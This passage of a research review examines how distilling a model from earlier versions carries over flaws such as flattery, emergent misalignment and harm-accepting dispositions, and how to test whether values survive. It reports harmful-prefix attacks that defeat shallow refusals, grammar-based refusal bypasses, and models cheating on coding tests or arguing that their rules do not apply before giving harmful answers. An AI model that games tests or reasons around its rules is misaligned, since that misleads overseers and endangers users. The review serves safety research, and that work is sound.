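Self-distillation meets the condition almost by definition, because the teacher and student are versions of the same model. If training starts from the earlier model, the student already has all its teacher's flaws, and the anchor tends to keep them there even if the new data would have weakened them. If the developer has since corrected a flaw, the anchor could bring it back. For example, a developer might train a model not to flatter users, then train it on mathematics answers from the earlier version, which did. The experiments on subliminal learning suggest that those answers could restore some of the flattery, though none tested this case.

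According to Cloud and colleagues, companies routinely train models on the outputs of previous versions. The technical report on Jupiter-N describes one such training mixture. To trace an inherited flaw, an outsider would also need to know which version wrote each response, how the developer sampled it and what the filters removed.

### Other models as teachers

Later work shows that a trait can pass between models that don't share a starting point, though the typical effect is tiny. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) repeated the number experiments on small base models whose initial weights and training data they could compare. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students favored the teacher's animal more than any control student did, and the median increase among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models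 differed in both initial weights and the order of their training data, the share fell to 19%, still more than chance would predict, and the median increase fell to 0.8 points.

Tang and colleagues found that the difference largely disappeared with on-policy distillation, where teachers that shared the student's origin had no consistent advantage. Using an unrelated teacher may reduce the risk when the student trains on text, but it offers less protection when the student trains on probabilities. These experiments mostly used a model with 160 million parameters and measured harmless preferences, so the effect sizes may not carry over to a large assistant's values.

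They also found that part of the hidden signal can be very simple. When they drew new numbers at random, matching only how often each number appeared in the teacher's lists, Pythia models still showed 40–92% of the original effect. OLMo models showed only 5–36%, and Cloud and colleagues had found that shuffling the numbers, which preserves their frequencies, greatly weakened the effect in GPT-4.1 nano. The signal probably takes different forms in different models, which makes a general filter harder to design.

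*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the teacher's trait acts like a steering vector, which the student learns to reproduce. A steering vector is a fixed pattern that, when added to a model's internal activity, pushes its behavior in one direction. The paper reports that subliminal learning occurs only with low-rank training such as LoRA, but Tang and colleagues also observed it when they trained all the weights.

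*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) studied 30 traits and found that individual traits varied widely in how much they transferred, while related traits formed consistent clusters. Developers who know of one fault therefore have a reason to test for related faults as well as for that one.

### What filtering leaves behind

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of learning from a misaligned teacher. The researchers misaligned copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with bad medical or sports responses, then used these copies to teach the original model. The teaching prompts were either everyday requests on many subjects or mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers to medical and sports prompts after teaching. Before this teaching, the original model scored 6.7%, and the teachers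 averaged 83.3%.

| | Everyday requests | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's text | 57.6 | 25.6 |
| Matching the teacher's probabilities on its text | 71.5 | 31.8 |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2 | 24.5 |

The mathematics data had more than six times as many examples but passed on much less misalignment. Some of the bad advice in the everyday responses may have been too subtle for a filter to catch, so the mathematics results better show how much misalignment harmless-looking text can pass on. In another test, the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities on the problems' reference solutions, which the teacher had not written, and the misalignment rate still reached 21.8%.

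In on-policy distillation, a student can pick up its teacher's flaws even though the student writes the training text. In a test with another model, Askin and colleagues removed the student's misaligned responses before each update. The filter kept 80–85% of the responses, and the student became just as misaligned as it did without the filter. The flaw came through the teacher's probabilities, which filtering the text doesn't change.

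The same process can also spread good conduct. When Askin and colleagues used an aligned teacher to train misaligned students, all three kinds of training restored alignment to near its original level. They suggest that this worked better than spreading misalignment because the models had already had extensive safety training. The result is encouraging evidence for anchors because the teacher's outputs on one set of prompts changed the students' conduct on others. But the teacher's prompts included requests for advice, so some of the benefit may have come from visibly good answers.

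Filtering by correctness has similar limits. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained one version of Qwen3-32B to accept a risk of harm to people when that helped it finish a job, and another to avoid the risk. Both versions answered science and reasoning questions, and the researchers kept only correct answers to questions both had solved. They then trained smaller models with different origins on these answers.

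In the ManagerBench test, a model must choose between its assigned goal and avoiding harm to people. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student avoided harm in 58.7% of cases after learning from the cautious teacher and 31.0% after learning from the other. The students' refusals of openly harmful requests showed no consistent pattern, so refusal tests alone would not have revealed this difference. The effect was weaker when the teachers were Mistral models.

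Tang and Yen traced part of the effect to about 2% of the tokens, where the two teachers would have chosen different words. Many were ordinary words such as "how" and "rather". Leaving these tokens out of the loss reduced the gap in harm avoidance from 27.7 to 19.6 percentage points for the Qwen2.5 student, and from 23.5 to 9.5 for a Granite model. Having another model rewrite the answers did not eliminate the gap. Finding the tokens required a second teacher with the opposite disposition, and a developer worried about an unknown flaw would not have one.

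*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a method that finds and blocks a hidden trait even if no one has identified it in advance, and reports tests on a single 7-billion-parameter model. The method relies on the trait appearing consistently across tasks, so it may miss a fault that appears only under particular conditions.

Filtering is still worth doing because it reduces the number of bad examples a model can copy directly. But a clean dataset is poor evidence that the teacher has no other flaws to pass on. Testing the teacher's own behavior gives better evidence, but this is also limited. Tang and colleagues found that teachers with similar measured preferences could pass them on to very different degrees, depending on how their training documents expressed those preferences.

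### How sampling can strengthen a flaw

Developers often change a model's probabilities when they sample from it. Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a limit p, discards the rest, and rescales the remaining probabilities so they add up to 1.

In a simple example where each possible answer is one token, a model gives a flawed answer a probability of 0.60 and two sound answers 0.25 and 0.15. Top-p sampling with p = 0.8 keeps the first two, which have a combined probability of 0.85. The flawed answer's probability rises from 0.60 to 0.60/0.85 ≈ 0.71, and the sound answer at 0.15 drops out of the training data. If the flawed answer had been the one at 0.15, it would have dropped out instead.

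Top-p sampling favors common behavior, whether good or bad. A model that admits uncertainty 15% of the time could lose that habit, just as it could lose a rare fault.

The sampling temperature affects how common each flaw becomes. If the model learns the sampled probabilities exactly, a temperature of 0.6 raises the probability of a flawed answer from 0.60 to 0.81 after one round of sampling and training, and after a second round it is the only answer left. At a temperature of 1.6, the cutoff removes none of the three answers, and their probabilities become 0.50, 0.29 and 0.21. The common flaw becomes less common, but a flaw that started at 0.15 becomes more common. Matching the earlier model's unaltered probabilities avoids these distortions but preserves the original flaw.

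*Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (2026) describes training a model on its own programs without checking whether they work. The sampling deliberately excludes unlikely tokens that might cause errors. The method can help even when most of the programs are poor, because its benefit comes from reshaping the model's token probabilities.

A student course project tried this method on emergent misalignment. The students fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on bad medical advice, then ran ten rounds of training on the model's own unfiltered responses, sampled with a temperature of 1.6, top-p of 0.8 and top-k of 20. Misaligned answers to general questions fell from 17.5% to 13.5%.

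The procedure did not help a more severely misaligned model. With the bad training at its original strength, it reduced misaligned answers from 10.2% to 5.8%. The students then made the bad training's effect on the weights five times as strong and ran another ten rounds, using a somewhat larger adapter. Misaligned answers rose from 15.2% to 19.0%.

The students' explanation is that sampling cuts off bad answers while they are rare but keeps them once they become common. They checked this by asking both models which historical figures they would invite to dinner. A group of dictators had a combined probability of 0.23% in the milder model and 1.58% in the severe one. The explanation is plausible, but each dictator's name had a probability below 1% even in the severe model, so sampling may still have cut them off.

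This evidence is weak because the project used one base model and one training run per condition, and because the fall from 17.5% to 13.5% amounts to 16 fewer misaligned answers out of 400. If the answers were independent, chance would produce a difference at least that large about one time in eight. At most, the result is evidence that training a model on its own samples can weaken a mild fault. It gives no reason to rely on this training when the fault is severe. The experiments with a replaced teacher also showed that repeated rounds can create new faults in a model that began safe.

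### Keeping old conduct on purpose

Even if the earlier model has no flaws by current standards, its conduct may not suit later models. *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, argues that the behavior developers choose for present models may carry over into far more capable ones. OpenAI writes its behavioral rules for roughly the next three months, and Anthropic expects its own to change in important ways. But these rules could last longer than intended for several reasons. Models may inherit habits from training data that earlier models wrote. Companies find it hard to reopen rules that many teams have agreed on, and customers build software that depends on how a model behaves.

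Forethought is particularly concerned about a period when AI systems rapidly improve their successors. Staff under pressure might train each new model to follow the previous one's rules because that seems cautious. Rules written for a chatbot could then govern a system that works for months without supervision. Self-distillation would make this easier, since the earlier model could supply the training targets and nobody would need to reconsider the rules behind them.

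The best reply is that an anchor guards against changes nobody planned. A developer can decide to remove or replace an anchor, but may never notice that training on mathematics has made a model less honest. Forethought also concedes that clearly defined, easily noticed behavior is probably not hard to change, because developers can write training data to counter it. Ordinary fine-tuning easily weakens refusals, which supports this.

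However, the concession covers only narrow behavior. Forethought expects broader attitudes and goals to be harder to change quickly, and developers most want an anchor to protect these. An anchor that preserves a model's character might therefore also make a mistake in that character harder to correct.

Tang and Yen found some evidence that later training only partly corrects an inherited disposition. After distillation, they trained students to prefer safer responses. Harm avoidance rose in every student, but those taught by the harm-accepting teacher still lagged behind those taught by the original Qwen3-32B. The gap narrowed from 14.6 to 12.8 percentage points for the Qwen2.5 student and from 16.6 to 7.0 for the Granite student.

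Forethought recommends preparing for changes before they become urgent. Developers could draft alternative rules, build the training data and tests for them, and try them on smaller internal models. Developers who use an anchor could also record which responses express which rule, so that they can replace the responses for a rule that changes and keep the rest. Forethought suggests that honesty and impartiality would probably remain good traits in very different circumstances, which makes them better candidates for long-term anchoring than detailed rules about what to refuse.

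Continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from its work after release, gives developers a stronger reason to use anchors. A model that learns from sales work might become more manipulative because manipulation closes sales. It might also reflect on its goals and replace several ordinary values with one simpler principle that has unwelcome consequences. If copies of the model share memories or weight updates, a change in one could spread to the others. Tests before release would then reveal less about the model people are using.

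Regular training on the earlier model's outputs could limit such drift. But some changes from experience will be improvements, such as learning to recognize a kind of fraud that the earlier model missed. Training on the earlier model's responses to the same prompts would also hinder those improvements, so a developer would need to review what the model had learned before deciding which old responses to keep.

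## Testing whether values survived or only familiar answers

A developer can run six tests of increasing difficulty to find out whether an anchored model kept its earlier disposition or only the answers it practised. Each test compares the earlier model with copies trained with and without the anchor.

| Test | What the tester does | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged prompts | Repeats prompts from the anchor's data | The anchor worked on the prompts it covered |
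| Reworded prompts | Changes the wording, grammar, format or language | The conduct doesn't depend on particular phrases |
| New situations | Uses tasks and conditions missing from the anchor's data | The conduct extends to cases nobody sampled |
| Pressure from the user | Insists, proposes a role-play, or supplies part of the response | The conduct is the model's default and not a thin layer |
| Further training | Trains all three models on the same new data without an anchor | The conduct is about as stable as it used to be |
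| Internal measurements | Compares the models' internal activity | The same mechanism probably still produces the conduct |

A pass means that the anchored copy behaves like the earlier model, faults included, where the unanchored copy does not.

No single alignment test can replace the others. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) compared scores on many alignment tests across OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 and found an average rank correlation of only 0.107 between two tests. A model's score on one test is therefore a poor guide to its score on another. Ability tests can't replace alignment tests either, because models in the progressive misalignment experiments kept their ability scores while their refusals disappeared.

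### Unchanged and reworded prompts

Testing the model on the anchor's own prompts mainly checks that the training ran correctly. If the model fails, the harder tests are pointless, but it could pass by repeating memorized answers.

Rewording matters because a refusal can depend on the form of the request. According to *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025), language models can learn to associate a subject with the grammar it usually appears in, and this association let some requests get past the refusals of GPT-4o and OLMo-2-7B Instruct. If every replayed request begins "How do I", training on them could strengthen the same association. Testers should therefore change the sentence structure as well as the vocabulary. They also need many rewordings, because a fault that appears in 2% of responses has a 13% chance of not appearing in a sample of 100.

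Attack success rates in the replay studies mostly come from new requests of a familiar kind. A model can do well on these and still behave differently in unfamiliar situations. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes models that learned to avoid risky bets with money. Where the training worked, the models kept this preference when the choice was presented differently. In the Gemma models, the preference also carried over strongly to choices about computing time, but only weakly to choices about saving lives.

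### Training that should have changed nothing

In 2026, AI safety researchers tested whether training a model on prompts where it already behaves as intended can change its behavior on other prompts. They used ordinary production models, usually a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters.

In one experiment, each prompt told the model to answer in the language given by a tag. The training prompts all had an English tag, and the model already answered at least 95% of them in English. The researchers fine-tuned it on another model's English answers to these prompts, then gave it prompts with a Spanish tag. The model had followed the Spanish tag before training, but afterwards it answered in English.

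The model that wrote the answers also followed Spanish tags, so it can't have passed on a habit of ignoring them. Similar training made a model write in English capitals when the prompt asked for Spanish, and solve math problems correctly when the prompt asked for a deliberate mistake.

Training on another model's answers caused such changes most often. Training on the model's own answers and two kinds of reinforcement learning caused them less often, but its own answers were still enough in some experiments. They were particularly effective when the prompt stated a rule with two branches, such as "write like a child if the number is below 0.9, otherwise like an academic", and every training prompt used the same branch.

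#### Variety and mixing

Varied training prompts made the change rarer. When the tag was randomly English, French or German, the model had to keep using the tag to choose a language, and it still answered in Spanish when given a Spanish tag. But when the tags were English, British English and Scottish English, the model learned to answer in some form of English whatever the tag. The training examples have to differ in a way that makes the tag matter.

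Adding unrelated data did not have the same effect. The change usually still happened when 90% of the training examples were ordinary instructions from public datasets, and it took fewer of the narrow examples than before. Unrelated answers written by the original model preserved more of its abilities and made the unwanted change less common than one of the public datasets did. This supports replaying a model's own responses, though the mixture didn't prevent every change.

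#### A stricter check on abilities

At first, the researchers counted a change only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. A reader objected that the training might simply have made the model worse at following instructions, as Thinking Machines had found when they trained a model on its own stored answers. The researchers then required the model to keep 90% of its scores on olympiad problems and on FollowBench, a test of following instructions, as well. Under this stricter check, self-distillation looked more effective at causing the change because it had damaged abilities less than the other methods, but the other main conclusions held.

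#### No general theory

Small details could change the result. Training with Spanish tags did not make the model ignore English ones. Training it to mention plants made it mention plants when asked for animals, but training it to mention elephants did not stop it from mentioning cats. Larger models were more likely to change than smaller ones, which the researchers had not expected.

One possible explanation is that training removes anything it never uses. Suppose a system's output is b + w × flag, with b = 0 and w = 2, so the output is 2 when the flag is 1 and 0 when the flag is 0. If the flag is 1 in every training example, any b and w that add up to 2 fit the data. Training often includes a small penalty on large weights, and among those values b² + w² is smallest when b = w = 1. The output is then still 2 on the training examples, but it is now 1 when the flag is 0.

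This doesn't explain why the model lost its response to the tag while keeping other abilities that the training never used. At least in self-distillation, the model also can't have changed to fit the data better, because its original behavior already fitted the data as well as possible. The researchers' best guess is that no short theory will predict which changes occur.

Much of what people call values is conditional, and anchoring a model to a narrow set of its own responses can erase a condition that those responses never test. Suppose an earlier model gives exact drug doses to nurses and only general advice to the public. If every replayed prompt comes from a nurse, the anchored copy could start giving doses to everyone and still match the earlier model perfectly on the anchor's prompts. A tester should list what those prompts hold constant, such as the user's role, the language, the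 date or the available tools, and vary each one.

### How far conduct spreads

It is hard to predict which new situations will reveal a change in values. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes models trained on liberal or conservative conversations. The political shift weakened on questions further from the training data, but it still affected a test of gender bias. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* reports that very narrow training can produce strange behavior far outside its subject, and that filtering out suspicious data may not prevent it. The tests should therefore include subjects with no obvious connection to the new data.

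Training a model to behave well in one area can also improve its behavior in many other areas. Jagadeesh and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with health conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. The resulting model outperformed one trained only on the standard data in 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. It avoided cheating on impossible coding tasks 40.0% of the time, compared with 13.6% for the other model.

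The rewards seem to have mattered more than the subject matter. In a version of the experiment covering many subjects, Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, and the model showed no significant improvement on a set of ten tests. They also checked whether the model was just recognizing tests and behaving better in them. The model trained on good traits won 14 of 16 evaluations built from real user traffic, although by a smaller average margin than on the full set. It makes sense to include prompts from real use in any test of new situations, because a model is less likely to treat them as tests.

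### Refusals that depend on the first few tokens

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) showed that a refusal can depend on little more than how the response begins, which the researchers called shallow safety alignment. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version, which had no safety training, gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the same requests. When the researchers started its responses with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%.

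The base model could already continue a refusal, so safety training only had to teach it to start one. On harmful answers, most of the KL divergence between the chat and base models was in the first few tokens. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the chat model continued harmfully 42.1% of the time, and this rose to 57.0% when it was given 40.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains why training concentrates on the first tokens of a response. Once a response has begun as a refusal, the later tokens are easy to predict, and a model learns little from tokens it already predicts with high probability. In the Llama models that Lyu and colleagues measured, the probabilities of later tokens rose sharply but stayed well below 1, so they must still have had some effect on training.

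Qi, Panda and colleagues experimented on older models, but *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow. Safety training doesn't have to be shallow, though. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that changing the order of the training examples made models suppress harmful text much more strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens of a response.

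#### What this means for anchors

Training a new model to match an earlier model's whole responses can make its safety look deeper than it is. The earlier model's refusals contain no harmful openings, so replaying them doesn't train the new model to recover after it starts a harmful response. If the earlier model's safety was shallow, copying its refusals perfectly will reproduce that weakness.

Averaging the divergence over a response can also hide a serious change. Suppose the probability of opening with a refusal falls from 0.95 to 0.50, while the other 199 tokens of the refusal remain as predictable as before. The divergence at the opening is 0.49 nats, but the average over all 200 tokens is only 0.0025. A developer should measure the first few tokens separately.

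Qi, Panda and colleagues turned this concentration into a defense. Their loss function reduces the training signal for a token once the new model finds it more likely than the earlier model did. The signal is multiplied by

2 / (1 + (p/p₀)^β),

where p and p₀ are the new and earlier models' probabilities for the token. They set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. If a token has become ten times as likely, the signal falls to 2% of its normal strength when β is 2 but only to 89% when β is 0.1.

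After ordinary fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat had an attack success rate of 88.9%. With a new loss that strongly constrained five tokens, the rate was 4.6%. Because constraining so few tokens was enough to keep the rate low, a low rate on plain harmful requests is weak evidence that a deeper disposition survived.

"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" tests a way to train a model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer. The researchers fine-tuned a chat model on refusals to 256 harmful requests, placing up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal in about half the cases. To preserve the model's other behavior, they mixed in its own earlier answers to ordinary instructions. When given the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the fine-tuned model continued harmfully 4.5% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the original.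 Its score for general helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. The model's own answers helped preserve its ordinary behavior, while the new examples taught it to recover from a harmful start, which the original model often failed to do.

### Testing character under pressure

In *Open Character Training* (2025), Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues trained three small open models to adopt 11 characters, including loving, sarcastic and malicious ones. For each character, they wrote about ten first-person statements and put them in the prompt of a larger model, which then wrote examples of how the character would respond.

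The trained model then answered ten questions about its character and values 1,000 times each, and held 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. Maiya and colleagues fine-tuned it on these 12,000 texts. They expected this to teach it details of the character that the original statements had left out.

They tested the results in three ways:

- *Choosing between traits.* The prompt named two traits from a list of about 150 and told the model to adopt one without saying which. A judge model identified the choice from the response. Training made the intended traits more common and their opposites less so, although the statements described only the intended ones.
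- *Breaking character.* The user told the model to stop any role-play and answer as its true self. Averaged over the models, the trained characters survived this better than characters produced by a prompt or by adjusting the model's internal activity.
- *Continuing someone else's answer.* The original model wrote the first response, and the trained model had to continue the conversation. A classifier tried to recognize the character from the new response. Its accuracy score, out of 1, rose from 0.79 to 0.95 for Llama when the training included the model's own texts, from 0.66 to 0.86 for Qwen and from 0.84 to 0.95 for Gemma.

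The last result suggests that a developer could have an earlier model describe its own values and hold open-ended conversations, then replay that text alongside the model's refusals and ordinary answers. Most replay sets leave out this kind of text. Maiya and colleagues used it to strengthen a new character, but did not test whether it protects an old one during unrelated training.

Their tests mostly measure how a model talks. The classifier could recognize a character from its tone, and the same larger model acted as both teacher and judge. Training Qwen to play a candid character who tells hard truths lowered its TruthfulQA score from 54.7% to 47.9%. A model trained on its own earlier outputs could likewise keep an honest tone while becoming less accurate.

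Jagadeesh and colleagues tested whether prompts could change the substance of a model's answers. A prompt that encouraged bad medical advice lowered an ordinary model's average score on health tests from 0.395 to 0.144, but lowered the score of the model trained on good traits only from 0.455 to 0.336. A prompt that encouraged careful advice helped both models about equally, so the training had not made the model ignore instructions in general.

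Some combinations of values may also be easier to keep than others. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) describes training a Qwen model separately on 64 sets of six values. The more closely related the values in a set were, the better the model tended to keep them when someone else supplied part of its text (rank correlation 0.43).

### When a model's values settle

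In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' stances on 11 subjects, such as immigration and abortion, throughout training. They sampled five responses to each of 50 questions per subject and had GPT-4o estimate the probabilities that each response expressed support, opposition or neutrality. They defined a model's value on a subject as the average of these probabilities.

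Most of the change came early in supervised fine-tuning. When a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the share of its immigration responses that were neutral rose by 38 percentage points and came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca instead raised the share of supportive responses by 15 points. Neither dataset was meant to teach political views, but 72.3% of the relevant responses in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

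Bhatia and colleagues then trained the models on people's preferences between pairs of responses. They conclude that this stage rarely changes values, because the two responses in a pair usually take similar stances. But in their figures, one method increased support on climate change by 27 points, a larger shift than Alpaca caused on immigration.

To see what happens when the stances do differ, they built a dataset in which one response in each pair supported a position and the other opposed it. Direct preference optimization, which trains on such pairs without a separate reward model, increased support on immigration by 53 points when supportive responses were preferred. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty towards the fine-tuned model changed it by no more than 2 points in either direction. Weakening the penalty allowed larger changes, so the penalty was at least partly responsible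 for keeping the model's stances stable.

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* supports the emphasis on supervised fine-tuning. Researchers applied supervised fine-tuning alone to versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had completed only the first, general stage of training. The resulting models performed close to the released ones on refusals, ethical dilemmas and cheating at coding tasks. Google DeepMind warns that the finding may not apply to other model families or later versions of Gemini.

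If this pattern is general, a version saved after supervised fine-tuning already has most of the conduct worth keeping. Any later round of supervised fine-tuning is then especially risky, and a developer should test the model several times in the first tenth of training instead of waiting until the end.

### A further round of training

Further training can show whether an anchor removed a tendency or only suppressed it. The earlier model should receive the same training for comparison, because its behavior may be fragile too. The anchored copy passes if its behavior changes no faster than the earlier model's.

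Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tried a severe version of this test on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. They first trained it to follow five rules, including avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. Part of this training used answers the model itself had written with the rules in its prompt. They then used reinforcement learning to reward harmful answers whenever a request was written as a math problem.

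After 60 steps, the original model answered 82% of such requests harmfully, compared with 60% for the models trained on the rules. By 120 steps the difference had almost disappeared. Rewarding rule-following on some of the other prompts slowed the change, but the rate of harmful answers still reached 65%.

Some of the training survived where the new rewards did not directly oppose it. Other models learned to cheat on coding tasks, but those trained on the rules still cheated on short writing tasks about half as often as the original model. The rules also included a preference for certain cheeses, which mostly survived, and one for American companies, which often faded even when nothing in the new training opposed it.

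Jagadeesh and colleagues found more resistance when they fine-tuned their model on bad medical advice. Its score on a general misalignment test fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model that had not yet gone through any reinforcement learning. The resistance may therefore have come from the extra training itself rather than from the good traits it rewarded.

### Looking inside the model

Internal measurements can show differences that don't appear in the model's answers. In the clearest case so far, replaying text and replaying logits both preserved Llama's refusals, but only replaying logits preserved the internal direction behind them.

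A model's internal activity can also indicate harm when its words do not. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes inserting, partway through a response, the marker that normally opens an assistant's turn. A simple classifier could then tell from the model's internal activity at the marker whether the text was harmful, and it was more reliable when the marker came later in the response. A tester could compare this signal in the earlier and anchored models. If the signal stayed strong while refusals declined, the anchored model would still distinguish harmful text internally but act on that distinction less often.

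*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) shows that comparing a model's activations before and after narrow training can reveal what the training was about. The same comparison on an anchored copy could expose changes that none of the prompts brought out.

Finding the same internal direction in both models is weak evidence that the values survived. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions corresponding to character traits form early in a model's general training and still work after it has been trained as an assistant. Even a badly behaved copy would probably contain them. The tester also needs to measure how strongly the copy uses a direction, and whether removing it changes the copy's behavior as much as it changed the original's.

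### The same conduct from different motives

On one view, matching a model's behavior across enough varied situations amounts to matching its values. Bhatia and colleagues' work fits this view, since they define a value as an average over what the model says. The language-tag experiments give the view some support. With one tag, the model could ignore the instruction, but with three different languages it almost had to keep following the rule. Across enough varied situations, few dispositions other than the original may fit all the earlier model's responses.

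The opposing view is that different motives can produce the same outputs. A model may refuse to write a phishing email because it would hurt someone, because a rule forbids it, or because the request contains the word "phishing". The refusal is the same in all three cases, so training the model on its earlier refusals can't favor one reason over the others. *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift* describes a related danger. If a model contains several policies for different conditions, training may change which one it shows without changing the policies themselves. Training on earlier outputs could then restore good conduct on the prompts used in training but leave a worse policy intact for other conditions.

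Khursheed and colleagues tested motives directly by giving three copies of the model the same five rules but varying the reasons for them. One copy received no reasons, one learned that it had to follow the rules because its constitution assigned them, and one learned that the rules served American interests. When asked to explain their choices, the second copy cited its constitution and the third cited benefits to America. Yet all three behaved much alike before and after the opposing reinforcement learning.

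The different reasons made almost no difference to the models' behavior, even under severe pressure. This shows how little conduct can reveal about motives, but it also weakens the case for worrying about them. However, each set of reasons had only one training run, and the models' explanations may not have described what drove their behavior. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) also found that teaching a model the reasons for good conduct did improve its behavior in new situations.

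By the end of the training that rewarded harmful answers, the original model and the models trained on the rules gave such answers about equally often, but their written reasoning differed. The models trained on the rules still had the rules but had learned to reason around them. In 92% of their harmful answers, they argued that the rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the original model.

A tester can distinguish some motives by building situations where they lead to different actions. In the phishing example, one request could describe the same fraud without using the word "phishing", and another could ask for a mock phishing email for a company's staff training. A model that refuses because of the harm should refuse the fraud and help with the training exercise, while one that reacts to the word would do the reverse. If the earlier model makes this distinction and the anchored copy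 does not, anchoring has preserved the refusal but not the reason for it.
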